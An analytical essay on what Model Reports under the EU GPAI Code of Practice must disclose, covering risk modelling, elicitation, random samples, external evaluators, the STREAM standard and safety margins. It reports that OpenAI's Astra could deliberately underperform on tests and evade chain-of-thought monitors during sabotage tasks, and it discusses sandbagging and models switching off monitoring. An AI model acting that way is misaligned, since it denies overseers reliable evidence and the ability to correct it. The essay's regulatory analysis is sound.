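A new model can affect risks well beyond its own users. Measure 7.5 therefore requires information on whether the model materially changes the risk landscape in ways that matter for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Code gives four examples:

- New scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it, may point to new ways of improving models. Other companies are likely to use them too.
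- More efficient architectures may allow a company to build a dangerous model with less computing power. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then miss models that it was meant to catch.
- Better methods of distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, could make large training runs harder to notice.
- A chain of thought that people find harder to read may make existing safeguards less effective.

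The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers monitor it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't.

OpenAI's Astra shows how this safeguard can weaken. In its safety overview of 3 September, OpenAI stated that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* cites the system card as saying that Astra's chains of thought are often shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and also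 found it more opaque than its predecessor.

OpenAI notes that most of the evidence for Astra's loss of monitorability comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but if OpenAI relied on the chain of thought to detect violations in those tests, the loss of monitorability makes their results less reliable too.

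The cause of the decline matters to a regulator. OpenAI built part of Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which passes information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found that such designs match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. According to The Stack, OpenAI is confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the decline, which instead tracks Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing out the steps.

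If OpenAI is right, other developers may face the same decline as their models improve, whatever architecture they choose. If it is wrong, the danger is that other companies will copy the design, which several of the experts Kahn interviewed feared most. Both possibilities concern more than Astra and fall within Measure 7.5. The decline also belongs among the limitations of OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools.

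Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account in July of how its safety work matches the Code. As a signatory, OpenAI must give the AI Office this kind of information in a Model Report, whatever it chooses to publish. The AI Office also needs enough detail about the architecture to assess OpenAI's explanation, and the public statements alone do not provide that detail.

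### How specific a "high-level description" must be

The Code does not define "high-level", the level of detail it requires when a company describes its architecture, its training and its future models. Signatories must also keep a "detailed description" of the architecture and give it to the AI Office on request, so the version in the Model Report can be less detailed. They must keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations on the same terms. The report must still mention every mitigation, because Measure 7.3 requires a description of all of them and does not use the words "high-level".

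Under the Code's recitals, the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the systemic risk, so the minimum rises with the risk. A paragraph on architecture may be enough for a model that resembles its predecessor and performs far below any worrying risk tier, but it would not be enough for one whose new design might affect the company's ability to monitor it.

A company can decide whether to include a detail by asking whether leaving it out could change an official's view of the risk, a test close to Chan's for specifications. By this test, the developer of a model like Astra should disclose that part of the network loops and roughly how much reasoning can take place there without written text. It could leave out the number of layers, which would interest a competitor much more than a risk assessor. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for vagueness in a Model Report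 than in a public document.

The AI Office could settle much of this. The European Commission says the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code, and signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs asked the AI Office for ongoing guidance on compliance. The Commission's page on the Code offers companies a form for the Transparency chapter but none for Model Reports.

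The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) shows what more specific guidance might look like. It covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and also considers proportionality. The same method would support a flexible reading of "high-level", with more detail for riskier models.

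Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that technical findings hide the decisions behind them, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. She writes that nothing compels companies to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible.

That criticism is fair for the descriptive parts of the Model Report, where a company mostly records what it built and installed, but too strong for the Code as a whole. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and must provide this information if the AI Office asks. They need not compile it beforehand, so an official who wants to know why a company stopped testing a model when it did will usually have to ask the company.

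## What the report says about risks and test results

Under Measure 7.3(1), a company reports the results of its risk analysis and any information an official needs to understand them. The analysis starts with a list of possible risks, continues with scenarios and tests, and ends with an estimate of how likely and severe the harm would be. Outside testers contribute to some of it, but the company does most of the work and chooses most of the methods.

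### From possible risks to an estimate

The company first describes how it searched for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. It has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. It also has to consider information from the AI Office and the scientific panel, and general research such as literature reviews, forecasts and expert interviews. It then looks at the characteristics of each candidate risk. Samwald and colleagues single out harm that spreads too fast for anyone to respond, harm that is hard to reverse, and harm that a few people can inflict on many.

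The Code requires the report to describe how the company identified risks, but not to list the risks it considered and rejected. If a report on a popular chatbot model does not mention public mental health, for example, an official cannot tell whether the company had a good reason to dismiss that risk or never thought of it. The company could make this clear by adding one sentence on each risk it rejected.

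For every risk it has identified, including the four compulsory ones, the company develops scenarios in which the harm might happen. It decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It then traces the steps that lead to the harm, which the Code calls systemic risk modelling, and describes the results in the Model Report.

For example, a criminal group with little expertise might want to shut down a hospital with a cyberattack. It has to find a weakness in the network, write code that exploits it, spread through the network unnoticed and disable something important. Suppose the group's chances of success at these four steps are 80%, 10%, 50% and 50%. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. If a model raises the chance of writing a working exploit from 10% to 80%, the attack succeeds 16% of the time. An official can then see that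 tests of exploit-writing matter more than tests of finding weaknesses, which the group can probably do without the model. The Code does not prescribe this calculation, which leaves out that real attackers can try again after a failure.

The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. In the hospital example, it may have assumed that no customer can let the model work unattended for days. If that changes, an official knows which part of the analysis to question.

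Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can use a single word such as "moderate", a position in a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. This freedom is reasonable because nobody has the data to put a reliable number on risks such as loss of control. But an official who reads "moderate" in one company's report and "unlikely, high impact" in another's cannot tell which company thinks its model is more dangerous.

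### Risk with and without safeguards

The company must compare the risk when its safety and security mitigations are in place with the risk when the model is "fully elicited". Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Testers may give the model more computing time, better tools or better instructions, or train it further for the task. They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the company's own scenarios, and give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging).

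In the hospital scenario, one company might estimate the attackers' chance of success at 16% with the fully elicited model and 3% with its safeguards in place. Another might estimate 3% in both cases because its model is poor at writing exploits. Customers of both companies face the same risk on launch day, but only the first company relies on safeguards to keep it at 3%. Anyone who gets past its filters or steals the model may have the 16% chance. An official should therefore look much harder at how that company tested its safeguards. Under Appendix 3 of the Code, likewise, the more a company's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including against people who try to defeat it.

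The better reading of "fully elicited" is that the safeguards should be switched off, although the Code does not state this outright. If testers used the public version, which refuses many dangerous requests, they could report a low figure for the fully elicited model and make the safeguards seem less important than they are. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work towards the full range of abilities someone could likely attain, and they want testers to have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

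### What the company reports about each test

The company must give all results of the model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For these evaluations, it also describes:

- how it conducted them
- which tests and tasks they involved
- how it scored the results
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human performance (where applicable), between versions of the model and between test settings.

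The word "all" should stop a company from reporting only the tests that went well, but the company still decides which tests are relevant. The evaluations can include sets of questions, simulated attacks, or studies that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding behaviour nobody predicted.

A score can mislead a reader who does not know how the company obtained it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's public report on its o3 model. OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can solve problems in laboratory procedures, in a format with one correct answer per question. o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no better. SecureBio, which developed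 the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires the model to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its limit and could no longer show an improvement.

Human scores can change how a model's results are interpreted just as much. Google's public report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and perhaps equalled them on the other three. Even this comparison is flawed, because the experts had answered a harder format of the virology test than Gemini had. A company therefore needs to report what the human participants did as well as how they scored.

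Test settings also change from one model to the next. According to the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI let o1 answer each question in a mathematics test 64 times and scored the most common answer, but gave o3 only eight attempts. For GPT-5, it apparently stopped scoring the most common answer and gave the model tools instead. Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten attempts on a science test. These choices are not necessarily wrong, but an official who compares the scores may attribute a difference to the models when it came from the test settings.

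Officials also need to know whether the company tested the version it released, since late training can change a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by a non-profit organisation, records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version. It also notes that Anthropic concentrated on biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. A signatory that left out chemical tests today would have to explain why in its Model Report, because chemical attacks fall under one of the four compulsory risks.

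The company must describe the access and resources it gave its own testers too. These include computing power, staff, time, and access to the model's internal workings or its chain of thought. A team without enough staff or time may not notice that a model failed a task because of a software fault or an unexpected refusal, and may record a lack of ability instead of running the test again.

### Five random samples

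For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A sample can be a question with its answer or, for longer tasks, a trajectory (a step-by-step record of what the model did). Samwald and colleagues intend the samples to help readers interpret the results independently.

Five samples are enough for an official to see how hard the tasks are, whether the scoring seems fair and whether the model often refuses to answer, but far too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, the chance with five samples is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

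| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

These figures depend on the runs being independent and the reader recognising the behaviour. Five samples without the behaviour prove little, because a behaviour that occurs in 45% of runs would be absent from all five about one time in twenty.

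Rare behaviour matters because people use these models so often. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 1% of runs, it will do so about 10,000 times in a million runs. An official is more likely to notice such a tendency if it appears in many evaluations. A report on 40 evaluations contains at least 200 samples, and if the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs in every evaluation, the chance of seeing it at least once is 87%. If it occurs in only one evaluation, the chance is 4.9%.

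Samwald and colleagues included two further rules that partly make up for the small number. Under one, the company must also provide any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, however unusual they are. If testers saw the model switch off its monitoring once in a thousand runs, the company would have to include that run, but the rule doesn't help if the testers missed it.

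The AI Office may also ask for "a sufficiently large number" of random samples from a relevant evaluation. The Code does not give a figure, but officials can calculate one from the rarest behaviour they want to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, they need roughly three divided by its rate, or about 300 samples for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. Someone then has to read the samples, which is a lot of text if each one records a model working for hours.

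The Code does not specify how the company should draw the samples or how it can show that it drew them at random. The company could let the AI Office pick the run numbers. The Code also does not require five samples from each version of the model. If a company ran an evaluation equally often on three versions and drew five samples at random from all the runs, there would be a 13% chance that none came from the version without safeguards.

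The Code also doesn't make clear whether the samples must include the model's chain of thought. It refers to "inputs and outputs", while Samwald and colleagues list chains of thought separately when describing what testers should have access to, so a company might conclude that it can leave them out. Leaving them out would make the samples much less useful for judging loss of control, because a model can give a harmless final answer after harmful reasoning.

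### Outside testers and security reviewers

Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Under Measure 7.4, the signatory includes any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, or links to them, and explains why it chose the evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. If they will see commercial secrets, they also need an agreement to protect those secrets.

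A company that used no outside evaluator has to justify this. If the model doesn't qualify for the waiver, the company must show that it started looking early and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each risk separately, so a company that hired testers for cyber offence but nobody for harmful manipulation should have to justify the omission. But Measure 7.4 requires the justification only if no external evaluator "was involved" in the evaluations, so the company might claim that it has nothing to justify. Clearer wording would have ruled out this weak argument.

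The word "available" gives the company more discretion. The company provides outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators still control the publication of their findings. Some reports are easy to provide. METR, a research organisation that tests what models can do on their own, lists reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and a company could link to them. But if a contract keeps an unfavourable report confidential, or the evaluators have not finished it by launch day, the company may say that no report is available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on non-public information.

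The company must also describe the access and resources it gave the outside evaluators, or arrange for them to send this information directly to the AI Office when it submits the Model Report. A finding of "no dangerous behaviour" is weak evidence if the evaluators had only three days and could not see the chain of thought. Letting evaluators report directly is valuable because they may be franker when the company isn't writing on their behalf. The Code expressly offers this option only for the description of access and resources, but nothing in Measure 7.4 prevents an evaluator from also sending its findings if its contract allows.

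The rules on security reviews are looser. A company needs regular independent reviews of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate. It includes any available reports from these reviews in the Model Report. If it has had no such review, Measure 7.4 does not require it to explain why, so an official may have to ask whether anyone outside the company has checked its security.

Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and can reach its conclusions freely. A testing firm that earns a small part of its income from a developer is less dependent than one that would close without that developer's money, but it is hard to say when payment becomes dependence. In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The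 European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that the experts welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns and suggested clarifications, including on the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its replies as its current views, which may change. For now, a company that explains its choice of evaluator has to interpret the criteria largely by itself.

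Outside evaluators test the model, but the Code does not ask them to check the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should also check those tests. The auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify the company's safety and security claims, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

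### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM, a voluntary standard published in August 2025, describes how much detail a company should give about a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it for the reports that companies publish, with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) about chemical and biological abilities, but much of it would also suit tests in other fields, such as cybersecurity.

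The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which ability and which threat the test concerns, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and an example question with an answer.
- Construction and scoring: the number and format of the questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities.
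- Performance: typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how well people did and who they were, or why a human comparison was not suitable and what the company used instead.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting the results, and any notable disagreements.

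Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to a single evaluation. Reviewers give one point for each criterion a report satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that companies often present safety tests in the style of a scientific paper but leave out the details that make scientific papers credible. They also cite companies that misled the public with flawed or selective evidence, such as Volkswagen with its diesel emissions and Merck with the painkiller Vioxx. To limit this, one of their criteria asks companies to decide before testing which scores would count as dangerous. A company that decides after seeing the result can always find a reason to call it safe.

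In one example, a company states in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science student, would be strong evidence that a model cannot give expert help in a laboratory. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. An easy test can rule out an ability more convincingly than it can prove one, and readers cannot tell from a score alone how hard the test was. The criterion on scores would also partly answer Martino Lena's criticism that companies' decisions about testing stay hidden.

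STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a company can score highly by fully describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. If some details are too dangerous to publish, they allow a company to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body instead.

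Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the public reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one evaluation in the three reports satisfied the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one satisfied it fully. Individual evaluations satisfied fewer criteria. The best in the Claude report satisfied 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report only five of 19. In the o3 report, a test of laboratory procedures satisfied 11 of 20, and a set of long questions on biological risk satisfied eight of 22.

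None of the three reports satisfied the other seven criteria. In particular, none contained an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have refuted the company's conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, described a private 33-question test on biological weapons so vaguely that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan.

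These scores involve some judgement. Two analysts usually assessed each evaluation separately before all three researchers settled the differences, and the companies could object to the results. The reports appeared before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed for their time, which suggests that other companies' reports were worse. They also had the impression that reporting was improving, so the scores may understate the quality of companies' current reports.

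### Where the Code requires less than STREAM

A Model Report that follows the Code would fill some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, but not all of them:

| What STREAM requires | What the Code requires in a Model Report |
|---|---|
| Scores that would show the presence or absence of the ability, and whether the company set them beforehand | Nothing explicit for individual tests, though the Framework has to contain measurable risk tiers |
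| An example question and answer | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| The number of questions and runs, with a measure of uncertainty | A description of the tests and the scoring, with no explicit mention of runs or uncertainty |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | A description of the scoring, with no explicit mention of graders |
| The version tested, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques | A description of the elicitation, and comparisons between versions and settings |
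| How well people did and who they were | A comparison with human scores, where applicable |
| Notable disagreements about what the results mean | Nothing explicit, though outside evaluators may disagree in their own reports |

The most serious omission is probably the measure of uncertainty. If a model scores 70% on a test with 33 questions, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. A company that treats 75% as dangerous could not safely conclude that the model is below that threshold.

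The Code addresses uncertainty indirectly. It requires evaluations to be accurate, relevant to the real world and reproducible, and its glossary mentions large samples, tests of statistical significance and agreement between graders as ways to show accuracy. The company can choose among these. An official could also rely on the opening words of Measure 7.3(1), which require the company to include any information relevant to understanding its results, because a score is hard to understand without knowing how far chance could have moved it. If the company still leaves this information out, the AI Office can ask for the detailed description of the evaluations that every signatory must keep.

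The Code and STREAM also differ on where the information should be. STREAM gives no credit for details that appear only in another document, because readers may miss them. The Code allows a company to refer to its earlier reports instead of repeating the details, though an old test description may no longer match what the company did this time.

### Comparing results between companies

Officials may be unable to compare two reports even when both are complete. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, human baselines and formats for their biological tests, and that the EU rules give them considerable freedom to do so. If one model solved 60% of its company's private biology questions and another solved 45% of a different company's, an official could not tell from those scores which model is more dangerous.

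Public test results often lack the information needed to repeat or check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in a single database. It found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in just over half of cases.

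These figures don't show that companies exaggerate, because two organisations can honestly get different scores by using different prompts or tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a difficult science test on several leading models and found no statistically significant difference from the scores their developers had reported. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Epoch AI's margins of error were several points, so it could have missed a small exaggeration but probably not a large one. However, the test measures general scientific knowledge, and outsiders can't rerun a company's private tests of dangerous abilities in the same way.

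A shared format would remove some of the differences. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one already used to record about 230,000 results, and Reuel and colleagues built their database partly on it. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, argues that results should be clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret the work of an evaluator in another. A shared format would show officials when two companies had used different settings, but it would not make the companies run the same test. The AI Office would have to do that by recommending particular tests or human baselines, at least for the four compulsory risks. However, developers could train their models to do well on a fixed set of tests.

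GovAI also points out that companies have mostly tested their models as the general public will use them, and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which vetted users get a version with fewer restrictions. The Code probably covers these versions, because its definition of a model generally includes versions with few safeguards. But a company could test such a version without examining how it vets users or what happens if a user shares an account. These details may matter more to the biological risk than another benchmark score.

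## The written case that the risk is acceptable

A company has to decide how much risk it will accept, because test results alone cannot justify a release. Measure 7.2 requires it to give a detailed justification, including safety margins, for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

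### From risk tiers to a decision

The argument starts from the risk tiers in the company's Framework. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald et al.) lets companies define these tiers partly by measures other than a model's capabilities, such as its propensities or estimates of the risk. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

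In the Model Report, the company compares its evidence about one model with these tiers. If the model is below a tier, the company can argue that the model cannot cause that level of harm. The company may still sell a model that has reached the tier, but it must then show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

A company may also argue that a model could cause harm but is not inclined to. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability, and treated the model's underlying alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, as the main safeguard. This argument is the hardest to check, because it depends on how the model behaves when people can't follow its reasoning. Alignment also offers little protection against a thief who retrains the model.

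The company must justify accepting each individual risk as well as the overall risk. Tiers apply to one risk at a time, so the overall judgement needs a separate argument. If a model poses four independent risks, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 7.8%. Risks can also reinforce each other. For example, a model that is good at breaking into networks is harder to contain if people lose control of it.

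### An invented example of a safety margin

The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, the tests understating the risk, and the safeguards failing. The Code contains no formula or minimum size for the margin. The example below is invented, and its method does not come from the Code.

Under a company's Framework, a model enters a cyber tier when it solves 60 of the 100 hacking tasks in a test. The new model solves 41, which seems comfortably below the threshold.

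The company first allows for chance, since the model might have scored higher on another 100 tasks of the same kind. A common formula gives the 95% interval:

41% ± 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 41% ± 9.6 percentage points

The upper end is about 50.6%. To allow for weak elicitation, the company adds ten percentage points, because outside testers got scores that much higher from its previous model than its own team did. This brings the figure to 60.6%. The model fails, and the company cannot claim that it is safely below the tier.

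| What the company allows for | Figure to compare with 60% | Safely below the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | Yes |
| Chance | 50.6% | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | 51% | Yes |
| Chance and weak elicitation | 60.6% | No |
| Both, after the same score on 400 tasks | 55.8% | Yes |

Neither allowance changes the outcome by itself, so an official should check which uncertainties a company has included as well as how large its margin is. A small difference in the score could also change the outcome. If the model had solved 40 tasks, the final figure would have been 59.6% and the model would have passed. Adding the two allowances is cautious. A company could defend a less strict method, but it should choose the method before it sees the score.

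The company could now treat the model as having reached the tier, add the safeguards its Framework prescribes, and argue that those suffice. It could instead run a larger test, because chance affects the result less with 400 tasks than with 100. It could also improve its elicitation and justify a smaller allowance, although better elicitation might raise the score.

Passing with 55.8% might not be enough, because Measure 4.2 also requires a company to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable. If the company plans an update next month that it expects to add five points, bringing the figure to 60.8%, it would have to address that increase before going ahead, perhaps by preparing the next tier's safeguards.

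### When the justification would fail

Suppose the company runs the larger test, scores 41% again and releases the model. Its report could include these two failure conditions:

- New tools: the model gains access to a tool that it lacked during the tests and that could help it attack networks, such as an automatic vulnerability scanner, and the company has not repeated the test with that tool.
- Better elicitation: anyone, inside or outside the company, finds a method that gets the model to solve more than 51% of the tasks. The ten-point allowance would then have been too small.

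Both conditions describe events that somebody can observe. A condition such as "the model becomes significantly more dangerous" would be useless, because the company would have to redo the whole assessment to know whether it had occurred. The Code requires the conditions to be reasonably foreseeable, but it does not require them to be measurable or require the company to state who will watch for them. The second condition helps little unless someone at the company follows new research on elicitation and tries the methods.

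The failure conditions should match the argument. If a company relies on its filters, the conditions should include the discovery of a reliable way around them. If it relies on the model's good behaviour, they should include signs that this behaviour changes when the model believes nobody is watching. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI has said it will not accept any further loss of monitorability in Astra. This is close to a failure condition, but in a Model Report it would need a measure of monitorability and a limit, so that an official could tell when OpenAI had crossed it.

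A failure condition that comes true is also a ground for updating the report, so companies have a reason to write few conditions or very narrow ones. An official can look for missing conditions by asking what would follow if each assumption in the risk analysis proved false.

### How the company reached its decision

A company's Framework describes whether and how outsiders, including governments, have a say in its decisions to develop or release models. In the Model Report, the company states whether such outsiders informed its decision on this model. It must also state whether and how independent external evaluators informed that decision. If a tester found a serious weakness, for example, the company should explain whether it delayed the launch, added a safeguard or went ahead anyway.

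Martino Lena uses Anthropic as an example of how much discretion companies have over outside input. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later it committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. She writes that good faith, commercial judgement or external pressure could explain either decision, and that regulators should not have to depend on such motives. The account required by Measure 7.2 would show whether a government institute had informed a launch decision, but the company would not have to explain why it had left one out.

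The account should also be read alongside the division of responsibilities in the company's Framework. The European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 distinguishes between overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. Executives who run research or products own the risk, while another executive with no such role is responsible for support and monitoring, including risk assessments. A board committee or independent body oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance.

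This separation is only useful if it affects the launch. An official would want to know whether the executive in charge of risk assessment finished it before the head of product approved the release, and whether either objected. Measure 7.2 does not expressly require names, dates or dissenting opinions, so a company could write "senior leadership reviewed the evidence and approved the launch", which would be true of almost any release.

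### Comparison with a safety case

The justification resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A safety case usually divides one main claim into smaller claims and links each of these to evidence.

In the invented example, the main claim might be that the model does not make a major cyberattack much more likely. This depends on at least three smaller claims: the model's true success rate is below 60%, a model with a success rate below 60% cannot break into a well-defended network, and users will not give the model much better tools than the testers did. The test score supports only the first claim. The second depends on whether the test tasks resemble real attacks, and a company that reports only the score and the margin can easily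 overlook that claim.

| Usual element of a safety case | What the Code requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the system is safe enough | A justification for each systemic risk and for the overall risk | What level of risk counts as acceptable |
| A chain of smaller claims | A "detailed" justification | The structure of the argument |
| Evidence for each claim | Test results, risk estimates and descriptions of safeguards elsewhere in the report | Whether to link each result to the claim it supports |
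| Treatment of doubts | Safety margins, limitations of safeguards and failure conditions | How large the margins are and how precise the conditions |
| Independent review of the argument | An account of whether and how outside evaluators informed the decision | Whether anyone outside the company reviews the argument as a whole |

A company could satisfy Measure 7.2 with a full safety case, which would probably be the clearest way for a model close to a dangerous tier. It could also submit a few pages of ordinary prose. Prose is not necessarily worse, since a neat diagram of claims can rest on poor evidence. But an official reading prose has to reconstruct the argument before checking it, and may not notice that the company left out a step.

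The lack of independent review is the more serious difference. Outside evaluators may have tested the model without seeing the company's argument or the tiers behind it. They could confirm the score of 41% without considering whether it was sensible to start the tier at 60%.

### The objection that companies grade themselves

The most obvious objection to Measure 7.2 is that companies set their own standard and then decide whether they have met it. In the invented example, the model would have passed if the company had started the tier at 65%. The company could also have used harder tasks or a smaller allowance for elicitation. A company that did all of this could present a careful calculation that was unlikely to stop a release.

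Martino Lena argues that, under the Code, companies justify conduct and criteria they have set themselves, and also decide what counts as an adequate justification. She thinks more outside experts would not solve this if they still grade a model against the company's standards. She also shows how a judgement about risk can look like a technical detail. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than risk missing one.

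How a company counts refusals can decide the outcome. If the model in the invented example had solved 41 tasks and refused ten others, OpenAI's method would count the refusals as successes and give it 51%. The upper end of the interval would be 60.8%, above the tier even before any allowance for elicitation. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 41% for the same behaviour.

GovAI, which is also concerned about companies' discretion, recommends linking each capability threshold for biological risks to a specific response. Companies would then have to decide what to do before a model crosses a threshold, rather than afterwards. The Code already requires Frameworks to outline the safeguards for each tier, but only at a high level.

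Neither the Code's drafters nor the Commission appears to have answered Martino Lena directly. The closest thing to an official reply is the Commission and the AI Board's confirmation that the Code is adequate, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* summarises. This confirmation endorses the Code as a way to show compliance, but not the tiers any particular company has chosen.

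Judging by the text of the Code, its drafters might respond that a fixed threshold could soon be out of date or could measure the wrong ability. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and want companies to advance the state of the art. Companies also have to justify their tiers to the AI Office in an unredacted Framework. If they change the Framework, they must include a changelog explaining how and why. An official could therefore see that a company had moved a tier from 60% to 65% shortly before a launch, and ask why.

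Martino Lena accepts part of this reasoning. She thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. Her proposed taxonomy would instead list the judgements a company has to make, such as how to count refusals, and companies would explain each choice. The AI Office could then see which companies regularly made unusual choices. This would be a useful addition to Measure 7.2, because officials now have to discover such choices before they can ask about them.

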